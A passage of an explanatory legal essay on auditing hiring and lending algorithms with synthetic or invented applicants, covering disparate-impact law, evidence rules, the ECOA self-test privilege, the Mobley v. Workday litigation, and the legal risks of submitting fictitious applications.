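*Hazelwood* concerned intentional discrimination, but the Court used the same comparison for disparate impact in *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989). Workers at Alaskan salmon canneries pointed out that the unskilled jobs went mostly to non-white people and the better-paid ones mostly to white people. The Court said the racial makeup of the skilled workforce should be compared with that of qualified people in the labour market, not that of cannery workers. If labour-market figures were hard to get, figures for "otherwise-qualified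 applicants" could be used. Congress overturned other parts of the ruling in 1991 but not this one.

The Court was more flexible in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), which concerned Alabama's minimum height and weight for prison guards. It accepted national figures showing that the two limits would exclude more than 40% of women and less than 1% of men. Data on actual applicants could have been misleading, because women who knew they were too short might not have applied. The Court also saw no reason to think that Alabama's men and women differed in size from other Americans.

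### Whether a generated pool could qualify

*Dothard* is the best precedent for a synthetic test set. The Court applied a fixed rule to a description of a population and counted who would fail, much as an auditor does with a scoring system. Courts have also accepted modelled data about race. In 2021, in a voting-rights case from East Ramapo, New York, a federal appeals court upheld a judge's reliance on BISG, which estimates race from surname and address.

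An employer would have good replies. The figures in *Dothard* came from measurements of real people, whereas synthetic applicants may depend on a guess about how race relates to qualifications, which is often the point in dispute. A set modelled on the general population would also fail the test in *Wards Cove* if the job requires a nursing degree. And if the employer has records of real applicants that include their race, a judge will ask why synthetic ones are needed.

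A generated pool is therefore most defensible when the real files don't record the protected attribute, or when the practice itself deters people from applying. If the attribute is missing, the plaintiff's expert may do better to report the full range of ratios consistent with the employer's files and the census. If the whole range is below 0.80, the employer can't attribute the result to an assumption about race and qualifications, though it can still argue that the census describes the wrong people.

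### Cross-examining a generator

Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever calls an expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony rests on sufficient data and reliable methods and the expert applied those methods reliably. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals* (1993), the Supreme Court suggested that judges consider whether the method has been tested, whether other specialists have reviewed it and generally accept it, what its error rate is, and whether any standards control its use.

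To answer the question about errors, the expert should give the audit error for the group in the case, measured on real records that the generator never saw. A high fidelity score wouldn't be a substitute. An expert who used MST, which hid large disparities in Yuan and Wang's audits, would have to explain why it didn't do so in this case.

An expert can make almost any gap statistically significant by generating more synthetic applicants. Suppose a screener selects 50% of men and 48% of women. With 500 synthetic applicants of each sex, the gap is 0.6 standard deviations, and with 50,000 of each it is 6.3. The expert should base a significance test, like a margin of error, on the number of real people whose data was used to build the set.

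The other side will also want to see the source records. In federal cases, a hired expert's report must include the facts or data the expert considered. An auditor who deleted the real records to protect applicants' privacy, as Yuan and Wang propose, may be unable to defend her synthetic copy. A company that expects a lawsuit must preserve relevant evidence, so deleting the records at that point could lead to penalties.

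### Matched pairs and intent

Matched pairs avoid most of the argument about applicant pools because they are evidence of disparate treatment. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Supreme Court explained that an employer discriminates if changing the employee's sex would have changed its decision. An auditor who changes only the name on a CV runs almost exactly that test.

Roesler describes mystery shoppers who apply for or enquire about loans in pairs. The tester from the protected group often has slightly better credit, so any worse treatment of that tester is hard to explain by finances.

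When software scores applicants, it is hard to show who intended to discriminate. A model may score a CV lower because of the name even though neither the vendor nor the employer wanted it to. A plaintiff could argue that using a system that reacts to race is different treatment because of race, but courts have not settled how far that argument extends. The argument would be stronger if the employer had seen repeated tests showing the effect and ignored them.

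### Proving indirect discrimination in Europe

European law is more open to evidence from hypothetical applicants. Under the EU's equality directives, indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule or practice "would put" a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule or practice is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. National law may allow people to prove the disadvantage by any means, including statistics. Once a claimant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer or lender must prove that there was none.

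A company can't always avoid this by withholding its records. In *Meister v Speech Design* (2012), the EU's Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else. It also held that a national court could count the employer's refusal to give any information as one of the facts suggesting discrimination. A claimant might use such a refusal and the results of a synthetic test to support each other.

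Britain's Equality Act 2010 also uses the words "puts, or would put" and shifts the burden of proof. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), civil servants challenged a promotion exam that Black and minority ethnic candidates passed at about 40% of the white candidates' rate. Nobody knew why, and the UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain it, which helps anyone challenging an opaque algorithm. But the court also said that the comparison pool should normally include everyone the practice affects, and that each claimant must have suffered the disadvantage personally. A synthetic set could help show that the group was disadvantaged, but not that the claimant was.

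### American enforcement in December 2026

Federal agencies have largely abandoned disparate impact, although most of the laws that allow private claims remain. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281. According to NCLC, a consumer law centre, the order directed agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulations and enforcement.

| Area | Federal agencies | Private claims |
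|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Ordered to stop using disparate impact | Available under Title VII, the main employment discrimination law |
| Home loans | Housing department proposed removing its rules in January 2026 | Available under the Fair Housing Act |
| Most other credit | Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule rejects disparate impact | Disputed in court |

Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal a statute. The Supreme Court recognised disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act in 2015, but warned that a statistical gap is not enough unless the defendant's policy caused it. The National Apartment Association's *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability* reports that the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money in December 2025.

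The biggest change for lenders is to Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA). From 1977 it referred to an "effects test" for disparate impact. The amended version, in force since 21 July 2026, expressly rejects disparate-impact liability. The CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact to supervise lenders and was looking for direct evidence of intentional discrimination, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

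The National Fair Housing Alliance, SolasAI (a company that tests algorithms for bias) and others are challenging the new rule in court. Consumer Finance Monitor reports that they didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies in the meantime. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, and the loser will probably appeal. Even if the courts strike down the rule, ECOA protects lenders that relied on it in good faith.

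In a related case, the US Chamber of Commerce asked the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals to rule that ECOA doesn't allow disparate-impact claims at all. In August 2026 the court upheld judgment for the lender. According to the Chamber's *Sixela Investment Group v. Hope Federal Credit Union* (2026), the court found no abuse of discretion by the trial judge, which is a narrower ruling than the Chamber wanted.

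State law may now matter more than federal law for car loans, credit cards and personal loans. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that the new rule doesn't alter state laws that recognise disparate impact. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general said they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, employment and housing (NFHA, 2026). A lender that stops testing because the CFPB has lost interest could still face a claim from a state or, if the loan is a mortgage, from a borrower.

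### Mobley v. Workday

The main American case on hiring software concerns Workday, whose customers use its tools to manage job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using Workday's AI tools and was rejected every time. The judge dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination but let the disparate-impact claims continue. According to *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate* (Columbus' BIN 1230, 2026), the plaintiffs say that Workday handled more than 356 million applications in 2024.

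In May 2025 the judge provisionally allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a collective age claim, and more than 15,000 did. Workday argued that the federal age discrimination law doesn't let job applicants sue over disparate impact. The Seventh and Eleventh Circuit appeals courts have taken that view, as HR Dive notes, but the judge rejected it in March 2026. In July she refused to allow an early appeal, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Whether applicants can bring these claims may therefore depend on where they sue.

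On 10 November 2026 Workday asked the judge to break up the age collective and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for wider class actions covering race, sex, age and disability. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence that its AI scored most of the people who joined the collective, and that each employer switches on and configures the features itself. It also argues that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the plaintiffs' data did not include it. The judge has not ruled on these arguments and will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

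Synthetic applicants could partly make up for the missing ages. One of the disputed tools, Candidate Skills Match, rates an applicant's fit as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", according to the May 2025 order in *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.* An expert could give it CVs that differ in graduation dates and length of career and see whether the ratings change. Because employers configure the tool differently, the expert would have to repeat the test on several configurations.

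Such a test could show that the tool reacts to signs of age, but not that it rated any of the 15,000 people or that a recruiter acted on the rating. For a population estimate, the expert would do better to infer ages from real applicants' graduation dates, where the files contain them, than to invent both the applicants and their ages.

Workday also says that applicants reported the same results, rejection or no reply, from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and nearly 500 that hadn't. This comparison proves little, because most applicants would be turned down with or without the software. The plaintiffs' figures include 27 million job offers in 2024, about one for every 13 applications.

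### The self-test privilege

Lenders might hesitate to run tests whose results could be used against them, so in 1996 Congress created a privilege for some voluntary tests of compliance with ECOA. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, government agencies and applicants generally can't obtain or use the report of such a test in a case under the Act. To qualify, the test must have been designed and used specifically to check compliance with ECOA or Regulation B. It must also create information that isn't in loan files or other credit records and can't be derived from them.

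Under the official commentary, using fictitious applicants can qualify, with or without matched pairs, but statistical analysis of existing loan files does not. The rule was written with human testers in mind and does not mention generated records, so the last three answers in the table are interpretations.

| Test | Is it privileged? |
|---|---|
| Statistical analysis of real loan files | No |
| Matched pairs written from scratch | Probably |
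| Applicants generated from public data | Possibly |
| Applicants generated from the lender's files | Doubtful |

Matched pairs written from scratch closely resemble the commentary's example of fictitious loan applications. An opponent could still object that a fixed scoring rule is an underwriting standard, which isn't privileged. The opponent could also object that anyone with the rule could calculate its decision on an invented applicant. The lender could reply that nobody had the information until it ran the test. The same arguments apply to applicants generated from public data.

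The privilege may also fail to cover a test whose synthetic applicants come from a generator trained on the lender's own files. It excludes information derived from those files, even if "aggregated, summarized, or reorganized," and an agency could describe a synthetic set that way. The lender could answer that its files contain no decisions on synthetic applicants. But a population-matched set is meant to reproduce the disparity among real applicants, so the more accurate it is, the more its result looks like something the lender could have derived from its files. Adding race from a census might help the lender, because the files didn't include race, but an agency could call that a statistical analysis of the files too.

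Since the 2026 amendments, Regulation B no longer recognises disparate impact, so a test that measures only disparate impact may not count as a test of compliance with the regulation. Matched pairs avoid this problem because they test for disparate treatment, which is still illegal. If a lender designs a test to check compliance with both ECOA and other laws, the privilege covers only the ECOA part.

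The privilege also doesn't apply in a lawsuit brought only under state law, although much of the remaining risk of disparate-impact claims comes from state law. A test that a regulator requires doesn't qualify because it isn't voluntary. Even when a test is privileged, the lender may have to reveal its method, scope and dates.

The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily gives any part of the results to the public, an applicant or an agency, or uses them to defend itself. It therefore can't advertise a good impact ratio and still claim the privilege for the rest of the report. It can share the results with an outside auditor working for it on compliance. Employment law has no equivalent statute, so employers often hire auditors through lawyers and rely on attorney–client privilege, which protects confidential legal advice but not the underlying facts.

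### Finding a disparity and doing nothing

A lender whose self-test shows that a violation is more likely than not must take appropriate corrective action to keep the privilege, which includes looking for the likely cause and extent of the problem. The CFPB's commentary says the lender must treat testers as if they were actual applicants, so it can't dismiss a bad result because they were fictitious. The lender doesn't have to compensate the testers. If the test used only pre-application testers, it also doesn't have to search its old files for real applicants who were harmed.

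An employer that ignores an unfavorable audit isn't automatically guilty of intentional discrimination. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that knowing about a harmful effect is different from wanting it. But if the audit also tested a fairer version of the system that worked equally well, a plaintiff could cite that version as an alternative the employer refused to adopt. The audit could also help workers suing under the federal age discrimination law, who can recover double their lost pay if the employer knew it was breaking the law or recklessly disregarded whether it was.

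Not testing is also risky, because any disparity exists whether or not anyone measures it. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing acknowledges that employers who look for problems may find them, but advises them to look anyway, with a lawyer's help if they are worried.

Testing and revising a screener before it has rated anyone is legally safer than discarding people's results afterwards. The Supreme Court drew this distinction for a promotion exam in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). The city of New Haven had thrown out firefighters' exam results because white candidates had done much better than Black ones. The Court ruled that this was itself racial discrimination, since the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. A synthetic result with a wide margin of error might not provide that basis.

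### Presenting a clean audit as proof of fairness

A company that says "our system is free of bias" because the system passed a test with synthetic applicants may be misleading people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against deceptive statements by businesses even if nobody proves the system discriminated.

In December 2024 the FTC accused IntelliVision of claiming without adequate evidence that its facial recognition software had no racial or gender bias. The company had said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC, it had used images of about 100,000 people and made variants of them. The settlement barred the company from making such claims without reliable tests. A vendor that generates a million applicants from 5,000 real ones and advertises "a million-person audit" would invite the same criticism.

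British lenders have a similar duty under FCA rules to keep their communications with customers clear, fair and not misleading. A defensible statement would describe what the audit measured, for example "changing the name on 2,000 invented CVs changed the score by less than one point on average". It should also identify the version of the system and specify whether the groups had equal qualifications by design, because the ratios companies publish under New York City's Local Law 144 can come from very different kinds of data.

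### Sending invented applicants to a live system

An outsider without the company's permission may have to submit invented applicants through its public website. In the United States, the main worry used to be the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation or to exceed authorised access. Many websites' terms of service ban false accounts, so researchers feared that breaking those terms could be a crime.

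Christo Wilson and Alan Mislove, two of the researchers who later audited pymetrics, wanted to create fictitious jobseekers and employers on recruitment websites. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a federal judge in Washington, D.C. held that breaking a site's terms of service in this way would not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, so he dismissed the case without deciding whether the Constitution protects such research. Other courts don't have to follow his decision.

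The Supreme Court took a similar view in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant had taken money to look up a number plate in a database he was allowed to use for work. The Court held that he hadn't exceeded his authorised access, because the Act covers people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them, not people who misuse parts they may enter. It didn't decide whether a contract can make something off limits or only a technical barrier can. An auditor who uses an ordinary application form is therefore fairly safe under the Act, but one who gets round a block or carries on after a formal demand to stop takes a much greater risk.

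Similarly, the preamble to the EU's 2013 directive on attacks against information systems says that breaking terms of service should not lead to criminal liability if that is the only reason the access was unauthorised.

The audited company can still sue for breach of contract. hiQ Labs, an analytics company, won an early ruling in 2022 that collecting public LinkedIn profiles probably didn't break the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Later that year a judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because its contractors had used false identities. An academic audit may cause little provable damage, but the audited company can close the accounts or ask a court to stop the study.

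### False loan applications

Invented loan applications carry a more serious criminal risk than invented CVs. Section 1014 of the US criminal code makes it a crime, punishable by up to 30 years in prison, to knowingly make a false statement to influence an insured bank, a credit union or certain other lenders on a loan application. In *United States v. Wells* (1997), the Supreme Court held that the false statement doesn't have to be material, so an auditor couldn't avoid conviction by arguing that the lie was unimportant.

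The wording of the law covers someone who invents an income to see whether the bank approves the application, though a prosecutor might well decline to charge a researcher who never intended to take the money. Most lenders also check an applicant's identity and credit history, and an invented person has neither. Using a real person's social security number to get past the check could be identity theft. Outsiders usually do better to compare how lenders respond to enquiries before an application, or to get permission to run records directly through the scoring model.

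Britain's Fraud Act 2006 requires dishonesty and an intention to gain money or property or to cause someone else to lose it. An auditor who plans to withdraw before the lender pays out any money has a better defence under this Act, though the lender might argue that she intended to make it pay for checks on her application. Submitting invented applications for private-sector jobs carries less legal risk in America, but making false statements to a federal agency is a separate crime.

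### The burden on employers

Fictitious applications waste recruiters' time. Kline, Rose and Walters sent an average of roughly 770 to each Fortune 500 company in their experiment. If each took two minutes to review, that would be about 26 hours per company, which is modest for a Fortune 500 firm but could be a serious burden for a small one. A real applicant might also lose an interview to a fictitious one. Researchers can reduce the harm by limiting the number of applications sent to each vacancy and withdrawing promptly when an employer replies.

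Software can prolong the harm. Workday's Fetch feature, for example, shows recruiters past applicants, so an invented applicant could reappear months after the study. If an employer retrains its screener on recent applications, the invented ones could also affect decisions about real people. Researchers should tell the employer afterwards which applications to delete.

A live test also has a scientific weakness because the auditor sees only the final answer and usually can't tell whether the software or a recruiter rejected the applicant.

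### Who can sue after a test

American law sometimes lets testers sue even though they never wanted what they asked for. In *Havens Realty Corp. v. Coleman* (1982), a property company told a Black tester it had no vacancies and told a white tester it had some. The Fair Housing Act gives everyone a right to truthful information about available homes, so the Supreme Court allowed the Black tester to sue although she didn't intend to rent. The white tester, who was told the truth, couldn't sue on that ground.

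This reasoning depends on a real person receiving the false information. An invented applicant can't be injured, and the auditor hasn't been refused a job because of her own race. In *Kyles v. J.K. Guardian Security Services* (2000), a federal appeals court let two Black employment testers sue under Title VII, but they had applied for the jobs in person. A synthetic test is therefore more likely to serve as evidence in a rejected applicant's case than as the basis for a new one.

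*Havens* also allowed a fair-housing organisation to sue because the company's conduct had disrupted its counselling work. The Supreme Court narrowed that basis for suing in 2024, when it held that an organisation can't create an injury simply by spending money to oppose something. Mayer Brown (2026) expects the challengers to Regulation B to face the same obstacle, since they must show that the new rule directly interfered with their core activities. A group that spends its own money on a synthetic audit may therefore need to show an injury beyond the cost of the audit before it can sue.

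European law is divided on this point. In *Kratzer* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that someone who applies for a job only to claim compensation isn't protected as a jobseeker. But since 2006, French criminal law has allowed prosecutions for discrimination against people who applied to expose it. An invented applicant may not count as a person under that law.

### Permission, court orders and regulators

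With the company's agreement, an auditor can avoid deception and run thousands of synthetic applicants through a separate copy of the system without taking up recruiters' time or influencing future training. She also knows which version she tested. But the company controls access and may insist on approving what she publishes. Before seeing any results, she should get written permission to publish unfavourable ones and confirmation that the copy matches the system in use.

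The federal rules on exchanging evidence let someone who is already suing request permission to inspect, test or sample relevant electronic records and equipment. Their expert might then run invented CVs through the disputed screener, though the company can object that the test would be too costly or reveal trade secrets. In response, the judge can limit who sees the results.

Regulators can sometimes demand access without a lawsuit. Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission can investigate an organisation it suspects of discrimination and require it to provide information. The FCA can make a lender pay for an independent expert's report. Under the EU's AI Act, a public body that protects fundamental rights can ask for technical testing of a high-risk system if its documentation doesn't show whether discrimination has occurred. The market regulator would organise the test, so the auditor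 wouldn't have to pretend to be an applicant or accept conditions set by the company under investigation.
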